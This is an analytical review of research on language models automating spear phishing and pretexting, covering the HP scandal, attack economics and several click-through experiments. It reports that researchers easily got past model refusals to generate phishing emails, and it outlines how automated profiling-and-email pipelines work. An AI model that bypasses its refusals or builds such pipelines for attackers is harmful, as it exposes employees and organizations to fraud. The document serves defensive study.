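# Language models and the reconstruction of organizational insider knowledge for pretexting attacks

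## Pretexting and what public traces reveal about an organization

Pretexting is the use of a false identity or an invented situation to make a request seem legitimate. For example, an attacker might phone a bank posing as a customer, or email a payroll clerk posing as a colleague. Someone posing as a colleague is more likely to succeed with organizational insider knowledge, meaning the things staff normally know and outsiders do not, such as who reports to whom, what people call things, and what an ordinary request looks like.

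Some of that knowledge leaves traces in what organizations publish. These public traces include staff profiles, job advertisements, regulatory filings and reports, and anyone may lawfully read them. Investigators, journalists and criminals all collect and analyze such material, which is called open-source intelligence (OSINT). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read much of it quickly. The worry is that they could also use it for reconstruction, which means inferring organizational insider knowledge from public traces without access to internal systems.

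Pretexting belongs to a wider category. NIST's *social engineering* entry, in the glossary of the US standards institute, defines that category as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that can serve an attack on systems or networks. Its most common form is phishing, in which the attacker sends deceptive messages in the name of a trusted institution. Several narrower terms recur in the research:

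- Spear phishing is a deceptive message for a particular person or group. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, adds that the attacker uses personal information to make it plausible.
- Lateral phishing is a deceptive message that comes, or seems to come, from inside the recipient's own organization.
- Voice phishing moves the deception to a phone call.
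- Business email compromise is fraud by impersonating an executive or a supplier, usually to obtain a payment.

A single attack can fit several of these terms because they classify attacks by different features (the audience, the apparent sender, the channel, the fraud). Any of these attacks can use a pretext. In lateral phishing, the attacker has taken over a real employee's mailbox and can read old messages and copy their style. Reconstruction matters for an attacker who is still outside the organization and has to guess.

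ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on IBM's 2026 study of 602 organizations that had suffered breaches. Attackers used voice or text-message phishing in 17 percent of the attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, and social engineering such as posing as help-desk staff in 13 percent, at $5.23 million. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, from Verizon's yearly report on breaches, also describes a shift toward voice and other mobile techniques. IBM studied only organizations that had been breached, so its percentages do not show how often such attempts fail. They also do not show how much the impostors knew about the organizations they contacted.

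### Structure, vocabulary and document conventions

Organizational insider knowledge divides into three kinds, and public traces are a better guide to some than to others.

Structure means who works for whom, who approves spending, and which team handles what. Annual reports and filings name senior officers, staff profiles give job titles, and job advertisements often mention the manager the new hire will report to. In an interview for Information Age's *Companies exposed to social engineers*, the former hacker Kevin Mitnick listed "the corporate structure, the organisational chart" among the things an attacker needs to understand. Structure also shows who has authority, and according to the same article, staff often will not question a request that seems to come from the chief executive's office.

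*Information Security Technology?...Don’t Rely on It* (Winkler and Dealy, 1995) describes tests in which security consultants, with the permission of company officers, attacked large financial institutions using only the telephone and four person-days of work. Winkler and Dealy found that knowing even one specific employee's name makes a caller seem more legitimate. This is probably because colleagues know each other's names, so a listener takes the name as a sign that the caller is a colleague too.

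Vocabulary covers the names of systems, teams, projects and procedures, and the abbreviations staff use for them. Job advertisements tend to list the software a new hire will work with, and conference talks and procurement documents can give away project names. *The testimony of an ex-hacker*, Mitnick's evidence to a US Senate committee in March 2000, describes how he used such vocabulary. Before 1992, he phoned employees of the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration and learned the name of the computer system and the commands they used to look up taxpayers. Once he knew "the agency's lingo", he posed as a fellow employee with computer trouble, and other staff ran the commands for him. People usually learn such language by working somewhere, so someone who uses it fluently sounds like an employee. Mitnick's account of his own exploits supports the value of vocabulary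 to an impostor, but he learned the words from phone calls, so it doesn't show that public sources would have supplied them.

Document conventions include the layout, reference numbers, customary sign-off and level of formality that an organization's documents and requests usually have. Published reports, forms and tender documents give hints, but organizations write those for outsiders, and an internal purchase request may look nothing like them. Document conventions are therefore probably the hardest of the three to reconstruct from public traces. They may also be what staff examine least, since a request in the right form looks like routine work. At the institutions in Winkler and Dealy's account, internal transactions generally required two numbers, one for the employee and one for the cost center. Employees used these numbers every day and gave them out readily over the phone, yet an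 employee number also worked as a kind of password when someone did challenge the testers to prove that they worked there.

Winkler and Dealy merged several tests into one composite story to protect their clients. They wrote that everything in it had happened more than once, but did not say how many calls failed. Their claim that almost any other company would have fared the same is the opinion of experienced testers.

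### How harmless facts add up

Aggregation means combining individually harmless facts into something sensitive. An organization can therefore reveal a good deal without publishing anything secret.

Harrow Pumps is an invented company with 300 employees. A press release announces that its second plant will open in April. A job advertisement seeks an accounts clerk to help with a change of finance software, also due in April. The finance director's public profile shows a February start date, and a building contractor's website lists the plant among its current projects. The company and the contractor had ordinary reasons to publish these. Read together, they suggest that in April a new director and a new clerk will be paying large bills to an unfamiliar contractor, through software that neither knows well. Harrow Pumps never published that conclusion and would not want a fraudster to have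 it, but a manager who checked each item separately for secrets would have approved all four.

The conclusion may also be wrong, since the software could be late or another office could pay the builders. Aggregation can yield a plausible picture that is false, and only a comparison with ground truth, the verified facts about the organization, can show whether it is true. Accuracy matters to an attacker too, because a confident mistake about who approves invoices could expose an impostor faster than vagueness would.

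People can also piece together information through conversation. Mitnick told the senators about "information mining", in which a caller asks several people in an organization innocent-sounding questions and combines their answers.

### Pretexting before language models, and without them

The best-known American pretexting case began with leaks from the board of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). Around April 2005, HP opened an investigation to find the source, and a second phase followed in January 2006. HP hired a Boston security consultancy, which hired a Florida firm, Action Research Group, which paid individual contractors to get phone records. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Northern California described this chain in January 2007, when one of the contractors, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty. The targets included HP directors, reporters at CNET, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New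 York Times* and *BusinessWeek*, and members of their families.

The contractors contacted phone companies by telephone or online and claimed to be the subscriber. They backed the claim with all or part of the subscriber's Social Security number, which Action Research Group required its clients to supply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012), the conspirators targeted at least fourteen subjects of the HP investigation and nineteen other people this way. The firm grossed between $20,000 and $30,000 from pretexting.

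Some people inside HP knew roughly what the investigators were doing. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), contains a January 2006 email exchange between Kevin Hunsaker, the company's senior ethics lawyer, and Anthony Gentilucci, its investigations manager. Gentilucci explained that investigators called phone operators "under some ruse" and judged the practice to be "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked." A week later Vince Nye, a member of Gentilucci's staff, called the method unethical and probably illegal and asked for it to stop.

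Members of the House committee disagreed about whether existing law already covered phone records. Congress settled the matter with the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in January 2007 and made it a felony to obtain confidential phone records by pretexting. In 2012 a federal judge sentenced Wagner to three months in prison, and the owner of Action Research Group and his son to three years of probation each.

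The HP affair shows that pretexting worked well without AI, but it shows much less about organizational insider knowledge, because the callers mostly posed as customers and needed only personal identifiers. Sutherland (2006), in *Verizon Sues HP Pretexters*, reported one exception from Verizon's lawsuit. In May 2005 a caller posing as a Verizon employee tried to get into an HP director's online account and failed. Three days later a caller persuaded customer service to switch off text messages to the director's phone, and within minutes another caller got into the account. Posing as staff turned out to be unnecessary in this case, though one failed call proves little about how hard it is.

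On June 3, 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin accusing China's military intelligence services of recruiting through professional networks and job sites. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* described it as their first of its kind, and the text is available as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*. According to the bulletin, intelligence officers or their affiliates pose as employees of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign-policy and defence analysts. They rank résumés by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information, hold video interviews and ask for a trial report. Then they explain that the client needs more privileged material. They pay from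 a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, with higher payments for more sensitive information. Holden (2026), in *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat*, reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

The fake recruiters' pretext is a false employer, whereas a lateral phisher would invent a colleague. The recruiters do not need to sound like insiders, because their aim is to get real insiders to talk. Public traces still matter at the start. In NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's security service, advised people not to say online that they hold a security clearance.

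The agencies also described aggregation, noting that many applicants have no direct access to secrets but that even unclassified information can be "collected and combined with more sensitive reporting" into a full operational picture. British guidance issued alongside the bulletin used the phrase "pieces of the jigsaw". The agencies said that the approach had led to prosecutions and lost clearances, but they gave no figures for how often it succeeds and did not mention AI.

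### New knowledge or cheaper research

People could do all this without a language model, but models are often said to make it faster. In WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT* (2026), on the news site of the security company ESET, Phil Muncaster argued that researching a target once took so much skill and time that it was worthwhile only for valuable targets, and that AI tools have largely removed this bottleneck. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise argued in *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks, that language models make it easier to profile people and personalize social engineering. Muncaster offered no measurements, and ESET sells protection against such attacks. Both works also deal mainly with facts about individuals, such as a person's workplace, family or demographic group, which may not reveal an organization's internal procedures, such as how it approves an invoice.

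Winkler and Dealy's tests help distinguish between a model that speeds up public research and one that infers internal information. Public sources gave the testers the names and positions of many senior officials and the projects they were working on. The testers got the internal directory, which revealed the wider corporate structure, and the two numbers that made a request look proper only by calling staff, and each call risked making someone suspicious. If a model did the public part in minutes, it would speed up research that attackers could already do, which could matter a great deal if it made smaller targets worth attacking. A model that correctly inferred what the testers had to learn by phone would give attackers knowledge that they previously had to risk exposure to get.

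The experiments and incidents need to establish whether an attacker with a language model learns things about an organization that a patient person with a search engine would have missed, or learns the same things sooner and for less money. Either would count as uplift, the usual term for how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without one. Researchers can measure savings in hours and costs, but they can identify new knowledge only by checking a reconstruction against ground truth. The most common measure in phishing experiments is the click-through rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. It captures neither form of uplift directly, and it does not measure completed fraud or intrusion.

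## The 101-person test of fully automated spear phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a system that researches a person online, writes that person an email and sends it without human help. In a test on 101 volunteers, they compared its emails with one written by human experts. They measured click-through rates and the working time that a model saves. Most of the team was at Harvard, and it included the security writer Bruce Schneier. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), covers the same experiment with a revised economic analysis.

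### Volunteers and consent

The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and main field when they signed up. Technology and computer science accounted for 28 percent of them, and life sciences and healthcare for 25 percent.

The researchers told volunteers that they would receive targeted marketing emails based on this information. They did not mention phishing or click tracking, because a warning would have put people on guard. A university ethics board approved the deception. Every link led to a harmless survey, the researchers explained everything afterwards, and no participant complained.

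Someone who has signed up for a study expects unfamiliar emails and may open them more readily than an employee would at work. But some volunteers may never have seen the emails. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues counted only 60 of the 101 as active, meaning they clicked a link or claimed their reward within a week, and suggested that the real click rates could be higher. Dividing by 60 instead of 101 could overstate the rates, however, because everyone who clicked was counted as active.

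### The emails and the models

A random draw split the volunteers into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received an adapted spam email advertising a paid research workshop.
- The expert group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion. It offered research work to students of any discipline, so the same text could go to everyone in the group.
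- The automated group received individual emails based on the system's own research.
- The assisted group also received individual emails from the system, but the researchers could first correct the research or the wording.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The team preferred Claude's writing to that of the other models it tried, but had too few volunteers to test several models on people. "Fully automated" describes only the work on each target. People had spent roughly 260 hours building the system, and they wrote and refined the long instructions for generating the emails.

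Most models refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got past these refusals. No model refused to research a person. Heiding and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well when a model acts as an agent with tools. Recruiters and journalists also have ordinary reasons to ask for such research, so a model would struggle to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

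### What the system learned about each person

For each volunteer in the automated and assisted groups, the system searched the web and compiled a profile, usually from two to five sources such as personal pages, workplace sites and social media. A sample profile of one of the researchers covers interests, professional and academic work, and colleagues. The team calls this level of detail hyper-personalization. The resulting emails could mention recent projects and collaborators, while an ordinary targeted email might use only a person's workplace or subject.

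The researchers rated the profiles on a three-point scale. A profile scored 3 if its information was correct and sufficient, 2 if it described the right person but offered little of use, and 1 if it described somebody else. They gave 88 percent of profiles a 3, 8 percent a 2 and 4 percent a 1.

The researchers assigned these scores themselves and did not report asking the volunteers whether the profiles were accurate. They could often tell when the system had found the wrong person, but a plausible mistake about the right person, such as listing a finished project as current, would have been harder to spot. The sample was also small, and the percentages are consistent with a total of 25 or 26 profiles as well as with all 51 in the two groups. Even if it was 51, with 45 of them good, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 94 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval).

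The system also started with each volunteer's affiliation and field, which, according to Heiding and colleagues, made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker working from a company's staff page would have similar details, but one with only a list of email addresses might not.

The researchers judged that 71 percent of the automated emails in 2024 needed no changes, up from 25 percent in 2023. The journal version instead compares the 25 percent with the 88 percent for profiles, but the 25 percent is a rating of email text, and the team has no profile scores from 2023.

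The profiles described individuals, so the 88 percent does not measure how well a model can reconstruct an organization. Of the three kinds of organizational insider knowledge, the profiles touched only on structure, by naming colleagues. Knowing that two people wrote a paper together does not reveal who approves whose expenses. In the paper's sample emails, the senders pose as researchers offering an opportunity, which requires no inside knowledge of the recipient's workplace. Posing as a colleague would have required knowing the employer's vocabulary and document conventions, which the team neither looked for nor scored.

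### Click-through rates and their uncertainty

The published rates imply the following counts. The intervals use the same method as the error bars in the journal version.

| Group | Clicked | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Assisted | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

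The automated emails clearly did better than the control email, by 42 percentage points, and even the low end of the interval is about 17 points. It is much less certain that they did as well as the experts' emails. Both had a click rate of 54 percent, but with so few people the true rates could differ by about 25 points in either direction. The sample was big enough to detect large effects, as Heiding and colleagues intended, but measuring the gap between the system and the experts to within ten points either way would take about 190 people in each group. A later field experiment had 7,700 recipients in all.

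The control email asked people to pay for a workshop, while the expert email and the sample automated email invited them to apply for something. Some of the 42-point difference may therefore be due to the offer rather than the personal research.

In 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email, a large block of text was mistakenly made into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the benchmark for human skill is still a single email, with an error in nearly half its copies.

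That email relied on little more than the fact that its recipients belonged to universities, yet it did about as well as emails tailored to each person's work. When asked why they trusted the email, about 40 percent of respondents in the automated and assisted groups mentioned the personal content, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group. The click rates show no extra benefit from tailoring, although a sample this small could hide one. Heiding and colleagues expect that the shared email would fail in a company or with any other mixed audience, but they did not test this.

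Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives the same 54 and 12 percent in a passage on how phishing has changed over the past year. An accompanying infographic, *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025), repeats them among its headline statistics. Neither passage includes a sample size, so a reader could easily mistake the numbers for measurements of real attacks.

### When a targeted attack pays

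Even if the system was no more persuasive than the experts, it needed far less human time, and this may be the more important result. An attacker who wants money should try a target only when

probability of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) applies essentially this condition to online crime. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, averages the gain over failed attempts as well as successful ones, and includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. If each attempt takes half an hour, which costs about $17 at the average US wage, only targets worth more than $1,700 are profitable to attack. If each attempt costs five cents, the threshold falls to $5.

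In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) had already used this reasoning to explain why most people never experience a targeted attack. He distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people. Better persuasion cannot make up for that difference in reach. In one experiment Herley cites, personalization raised the success rate from 16 to 72 percent, a factor of 4.5, which happens to match the ratio between Heiding's automated and control groups. A targeted attacker therefore has to choose victims worth far more than average and be able to recognize them. Such victims are rare because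 wealth is so concentrated that under 2 percent of Americans have more than the average.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 technical report from Microsoft, illustrates the point with dogs. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. At the speed of Heiding's team, a million such searches by hand would take about 390,000 hours. The automated system would do them for $40,000, at four cents each, provided that the names were online.

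Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose targets. In an example from Herley, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, and the attacker must succeed in one attempt in 20 to break even. The attacker must therefore find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and few traits are that informative. If lower costs let the attacker break even on one success in 1,000 attempts, the trait need only be ten times as common. A job title on a staff page that shows who handles payments might well be enough.

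Heiding's system cost about four cents per email, which is still a lot by the standards of spam. Herley calculated that personalization is worth less than $0.00002 extra per email at the returns of an ordinary spam campaign, and the system cost about 2,000 times as much. An attacker who used it to write to everyone would probably lose money. The system adds a middle group of targets, people and small firms that are worth too little to justify half an hour of a criminal's time but much more than a random address.

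Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar argument about cyberattacks in general. Until now, they write, attackers could put great effort into one valuable target or use a crude attack on millions, and language models could let them combine the two. They also argue that unreliability is a minor drawback for a criminal, because a tool that fails 10 percent of the time loses only about 10 percent of the proceeds. By this reasoning, a few profiles of the wrong person would hardly matter. That seems right when the targets don't know each other, but inside an organization, one employee who recognizes an impostor can warn everyone else, so a wrong guess can lose the attacker more than one target.

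### The study's cost figures

To measure the time saved, two of the researchers did the system's job by hand for four targets. Researching each person took about 23 minutes and writing the email took 10, or 34 minutes in total. In the assisted group, human corrections averaged 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, 92 percent less. The researchers corrected the profile in 8 percent of cases and the text in 48 percent, usually by changing a word or two, and concluded that human help was already becoming redundant. Without any human checking, the only cost was about four cents per email for using the models.

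To calculate the profit, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack is worth $136, an industry estimate. No credible figure exists for how often a click leads to a payoff, so they used the rates at which legitimate marketing turns visitors into customers: 0.6, 2.35 or 7.9 percent. At the middle rate, an automated email earns an average of 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. They allowed one minute of human time for each automated email and 30 minutes for each expert one. At US wages, the automated attacker then makes $66 an hour more than an ordinary job would pay, and the expert makes $31 less.

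The team estimated that building the system cost $16,120 in wages. An attacker in a low-wage country would recover this after writing to about 9,900 people at the middle rate, about 2,800 at the highest rate, or about 46,000 at the lowest.

According to the study's abstract, automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but the ratio varies widely with the assumptions. In the journal version, experts make a profit in only two of six scenarios, both with low foreign wages. In those two, automated phishing earns about 36 and 80 times as much per hour as the experts do.

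More seriously, the team counted 30 minutes of work for every recipient, although the experts had written one email that went to all 24. Half an hour divided among 24 people is 75 seconds each. With that correction, the study's formula gives the experts a profit of about $48 an hour at US wages, fairly close to the automated system's $66. A good shared email is cheap when the recipients have a lot in common. Automation has a much clearer cost advantage when every target needs a different message, as the finance staff of a thousand small companies might.

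The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so it probably overstates the profits, as the researchers acknowledge. Herley considers this step the hard part of much online crime. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs accomplices to move the money on before anyone notices. In business email compromise, the attacker may instead persuade an employee to send the payment, and a single fraud can bring in millions of dollars. The difference between four cents and half an hour of research hardly affects whether such an attack is worthwhile. Finding out something about the organization that makes the request believable could matter more, but the experiment did not test whether a model does this.

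The test also used models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. By the time Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025, a small model could already pick sensitive information out of emails more precisely than the original GPT-4 could at its launch, for a hundredth of the price. Current models could presumably do the same research more thoroughly or for less money, which would make less valuable targets worth attacking. Click-through rates may improve less, since some people never open the email, however good it is.

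## The field experiment with 7,700 recipients

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues targeted employees at work, and their system started with only an email address. This was a harder and more realistic test than the 101-person one, whose volunteers had signed up for a study and told the researchers where they worked or studied. The team, based mainly in Berlin and Bochum, presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

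### Recipients and consent

The recipients were 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The experiment was part of the university's existing compulsory phishing training, in which its security office sends staff harmless imitations of phishing emails.

Because the training was compulsory, recipients did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. The university's administration, its staff-elected personnel council and the data protection officers of both institutions approved the plan instead. The council insisted on anonymous click data so that no employee could get into trouble for clicking. According to Czybik and colleagues, a right to withdraw would have forced them to record who had clicked. They read every personalized email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate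 content.

They also argued that the experiment added little risk, since staff would have received test phishing emails anyway. This argument is more convincing for the emails than for the research behind them, because ordinary phishing training doesn't involve compiling a profile of each employee. The team kept the profiles on its own secured servers and promised to delete them when the study ended.

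A week before the first email, all staff received a briefing with training material. It told them that a phishing exercise was coming, though not exactly when, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The emails went out over two weeks, and anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise.

### From an address to an email

The system searched the web for each email address and collected the text of the top results. One language model extracted the information about the address's owner, and another turned it into a short profile. A third model chose a suitable sender from a list of invented people, and a fine-tuned version of the same model wrote the email. All were small models running on the team's own hardware. An attacker might prefer such models for secrecy, and the university's privacy rules required them.

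The search found public information about 4,010 employees, or 52 percent. It found nothing about the other 3,731, who therefore received only generic emails.

The invented senders in the experiment belonged to outside organizations and mostly wrote about conferences, seminars and possible collaborations. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of pretext that opens *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. That example is an email "apparently from a colleague" that mentions a current project. The generic emails relied more on knowledge of the university. One asked staff to change their password for the university's file-sharing platform, and the other invited them to a survey about its internal communication. But the researchers supplied that knowledge themselves, so the results do not show whether a model could have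 reconstructed it from public information.

### Click-through rates

From the employees with public information, the researchers drew 100 at random to receive a personalized email written by a person, and 600 to receive a generic email. The remaining 3,310 received emails that the models had personalized. The rates below are shares of delivered emails. (The paper gives 10.0 percent for the models' personalized emails because it also counts 133 that never arrived.)

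| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by models | With public information | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | With public information | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic | With public information | 32 of 547 | 5.9% |
| Generic | Without public information | 112 of 3,106 | 3.6% |

The generic email written by a person had a click rate of 4.1 percent, and the one written by GPT-4o had a rate of 3.7 percent, so having a model write the text made little difference by itself.

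Czybik and colleagues report that personalization increased clicks 2.74-fold. They divided the click rate for all personalized emails, 10.8 percent, by the rate for all generic ones, 3.9 percent. The 10.8 percent includes the emails that a person wrote, so it somewhat overstates what the models achieved. A bigger problem is that most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who may differ from the rest. The mail server rejected 17 percent of the emails to this group, compared with 9 percent of the generic emails to people with public information. A larger share of the first group's working mailboxes may also have been dormant, which would have lowered the click rate for generic emails.

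The random draw allows a fairer comparison. Among people with public information, 10.4 percent clicked on the models' personalized emails and 5.9 percent on the generic ones, a ratio of 1.8 (95 percent interval about 1.25 to 2.5). This ratio still does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also had different topics. Staff had seen password emails like the generic one in earlier training, and may have recognized it more quickly than an invitation to a conference.

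A ratio also doesn't show the rate it starts from. A 2.74-fold increase would add fewer than two clicks per thousand emails if 0.1 percent of people clicked on a generic email, but 52 per hundred if 30 percent did. In Braunschweig, the increase was about seven clicks per hundred emails, or four to five in the fairer comparison.

The baseline click rate can also vary within one organization. In two training rounds at the same university in 2024, 5.3 percent of academic staff and 7.0 percent of other staff clicked on generic emails. The models' 10.4 percent would be 2.0 or 1.5 times as high as those rates. The press release also gives two different ratios, "three times as effective" at the top and 2.4 times in the text.

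The absolute rates are more useful for judging the danger to an organization. Suppose an attacker writes to people who click independently, at the rates from the fairer comparison. With a single target, personalization raises the chance of a click from 6 to 10 percent. With ten targets, the chance that at least one clicks rises from 45 to 67 percent. With a hundred targets, that chance is above 99 percent with or without personalization. Personalization therefore matters most to an attacker who needs a particular person or a small team, such as the two or three people who can approve a payment. An attacker who only needs somebody in a large organization to click can use a generic email.

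### Longer profiles and a human writer

The researchers divided the people with public information into three similarly sized groups by profile length. They expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails, but the people with the longest profiles clicked least.

| Profile | Clicked on models' personalized email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
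| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalization made almost no difference for people with long profiles. They were about as likely as other recipients to click on a generic email, so general caution does not seem to explain the result, although the groups that received generic emails were small.

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, and so lost specific details. Their measurements only weakly support this. A typical email repeated 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one, a difference that could hardly halve the click rate. Long profiles may belong to senior academics, who are used to ignoring invitations from strangers, or may more often combine information about two people with similar names. The study did not test either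 possibility.

The human-written emails show that the public information could support much better messages, and that the system was limited by how its small models used that information. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, with the same sources and invented senders as the models. Of the 99 people who received these emails, 24 percent clicked, more than twice the models' rate. With so few recipients, the true rate could be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent, still well above 10 percent.

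The researchers treat 24 percent as an upper bound for better models, but this seems unjustified, since a strong model could read far more about a target than a person can in five minutes. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, though the team did not measure clicks. The models available in late 2026 would probably close much of the gap.

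The models were still far cheaper. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $120, or three cents per email. Seven minutes of a person's time costs about $4 at the average US wage. Each click therefore cost about 29 cents for the models and $17 for the person, excluding the cost of building the system.

### Why fewer people clicked than in the 101-person test

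In the 101-person test, 54 percent of recipients clicked on the automated emails and 12 percent on the control email. The weaker models in Braunschweig explain only part of the gap between the two automated systems. Human writers also did much worse there, with 24 percent compared with 54 percent for the experts in the earlier test. That 30-point difference is about two-thirds of the gap between the automated systems. The fraction is rough because both human samples were small and the writers worked differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the recipients and the emails.

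Recruitment probably had a large effect on click rates. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails at an address they had just given and presumably read. In Braunschweig, the university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier, and they had regular training. Some recipients were on vacation or no longer used their addresses. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more without a warning, and they regard their own rates as a lower bound.

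The messages also differed in how well they suited their recipients. An offer to join a research project is attractive to a student looking for experience. A conference invitation was less suited to the Braunschweig group, because many of its members were administrators or technicians, and academics receive many invitations to conferences they don't want to attend.

Mail filtering cannot explain why click rates were lower in Braunschweig than in the earlier 101-person test. The university exempted the test emails from its spam filter, while the emails in the earlier test had to pass whatever filters the volunteers' mail providers used, which could have lowered the earlier rates. The exemption may not have mattered much, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team ran them through it.

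Neither experiment gives a general click rate for AI-written spear phishing. The Braunschweig rates are the better guide to a trained workforce that has been told to expect phishing. Rates could be higher at a company without such training. Both studies took place at universities, where staff pages are unusually informative and strangers often have a good reason to write to staff.

### Wrong names and invented details

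Czybik and colleagues did not measure how often their system profiled the wrong person. They noticed that it sometimes blended people with similar names, and they gave more weight to pages that contained the exact email address. University websites often print a person's address next to their name and job, which makes identification fairly easy. In the 101-person test, where the system started with more information, 4 percent of profiles were of the wrong person.

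Identifying someone is much harder when their email address is the only clue. For the master's thesis *Artificial Scams* at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Maroni built a system that guesses the owner's name from the address, looks for matching social media profiles and writes an email about one of the person's interests. Maroni checked each step against ground truth.

The system's guesses included the correct name for 91 percent of 2,000 internal addresses from the energy company Enron, whose emails are a standard research collection. Enron's addresses followed a regular pattern, and the model may have seen the collection in training. The figure fell to 47 percent for 1,821 outside addresses in the same collection and was 56 percent for 152 addresses from personal websites. For the personal website addresses, the system never identified the owner's company correctly, often because it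 mistook a personal web domain for the name of an employer. A company that builds every address from first and last names therefore makes its employees' names easier to guess, while a private address may contain no useful clue.

Early mistakes carried through to the emails. Maroni judged the chosen topic relevant in 86 percent of cases when comparing it with the profiles the system had found, but in only 51 percent when comparing it with the real person's profiles. Anyone who checked the emails only against the system's own research would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. Similarly, a reconstruction of an organization could be consistent and detailed but describe the wrong department or an old reporting line.

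Maroni also sent personalized emails to 28 students who had volunteered, and eight clicked. The university's IT department selected 28 other students to receive a generic email, and one clicked. This is an eightfold difference, but one more click in the generic group would have halved it. Seven of the 14 students whose personalized email had a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose topic was irrelevant or generic. None of the five students whom the system addressed by the wrong name clicked, but this would happen about one time in six even if names made no difference. Two recipients wrote back to correct a mistake, one about a name and one about an interest. An attacker might welcome such replies, but they also show that people notice these errors.

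*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) supports this with a survey about workplace messages written by models. Participants found the most personalized messages the most convincing and were more likely to say they would click. Details that fitted their role and routines made a message more credible, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. Messages that mentioned a coworker also did well, but all of them were in the most personalized group, so the survey cannot separate the coworker's effect from that of the other details. Participants also knew they were judging phishing, and their answers may differ from what they would do at work.

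A system can also find the right person and still get the details wrong. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) started from 200 public Instagram accounts, so its system never had to identify the account owners. Five language models wrote nearly 18,000 emails based on the posts. Ten to 15 posts were enough to learn most of what an account revealed. A typical account mentioned eight or nine named entities, such as people, places and organizations, but the emails contained 17 to 50, most of them invented. Usually only one or two details came from the person's posts.

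The researchers had 70 paid participants rate emails for suspiciousness and sent none of the models' emails to the account owners. Each participant rated ordinary business emails and either a selection of the models' emails or real phishing emails. On a five-point scale, the models' emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The participants who saw the models' emails gave the ordinary emails an average of 3.11, so they found the models' emails slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. But they were reading messages meant for strangers and could not know which details were false.

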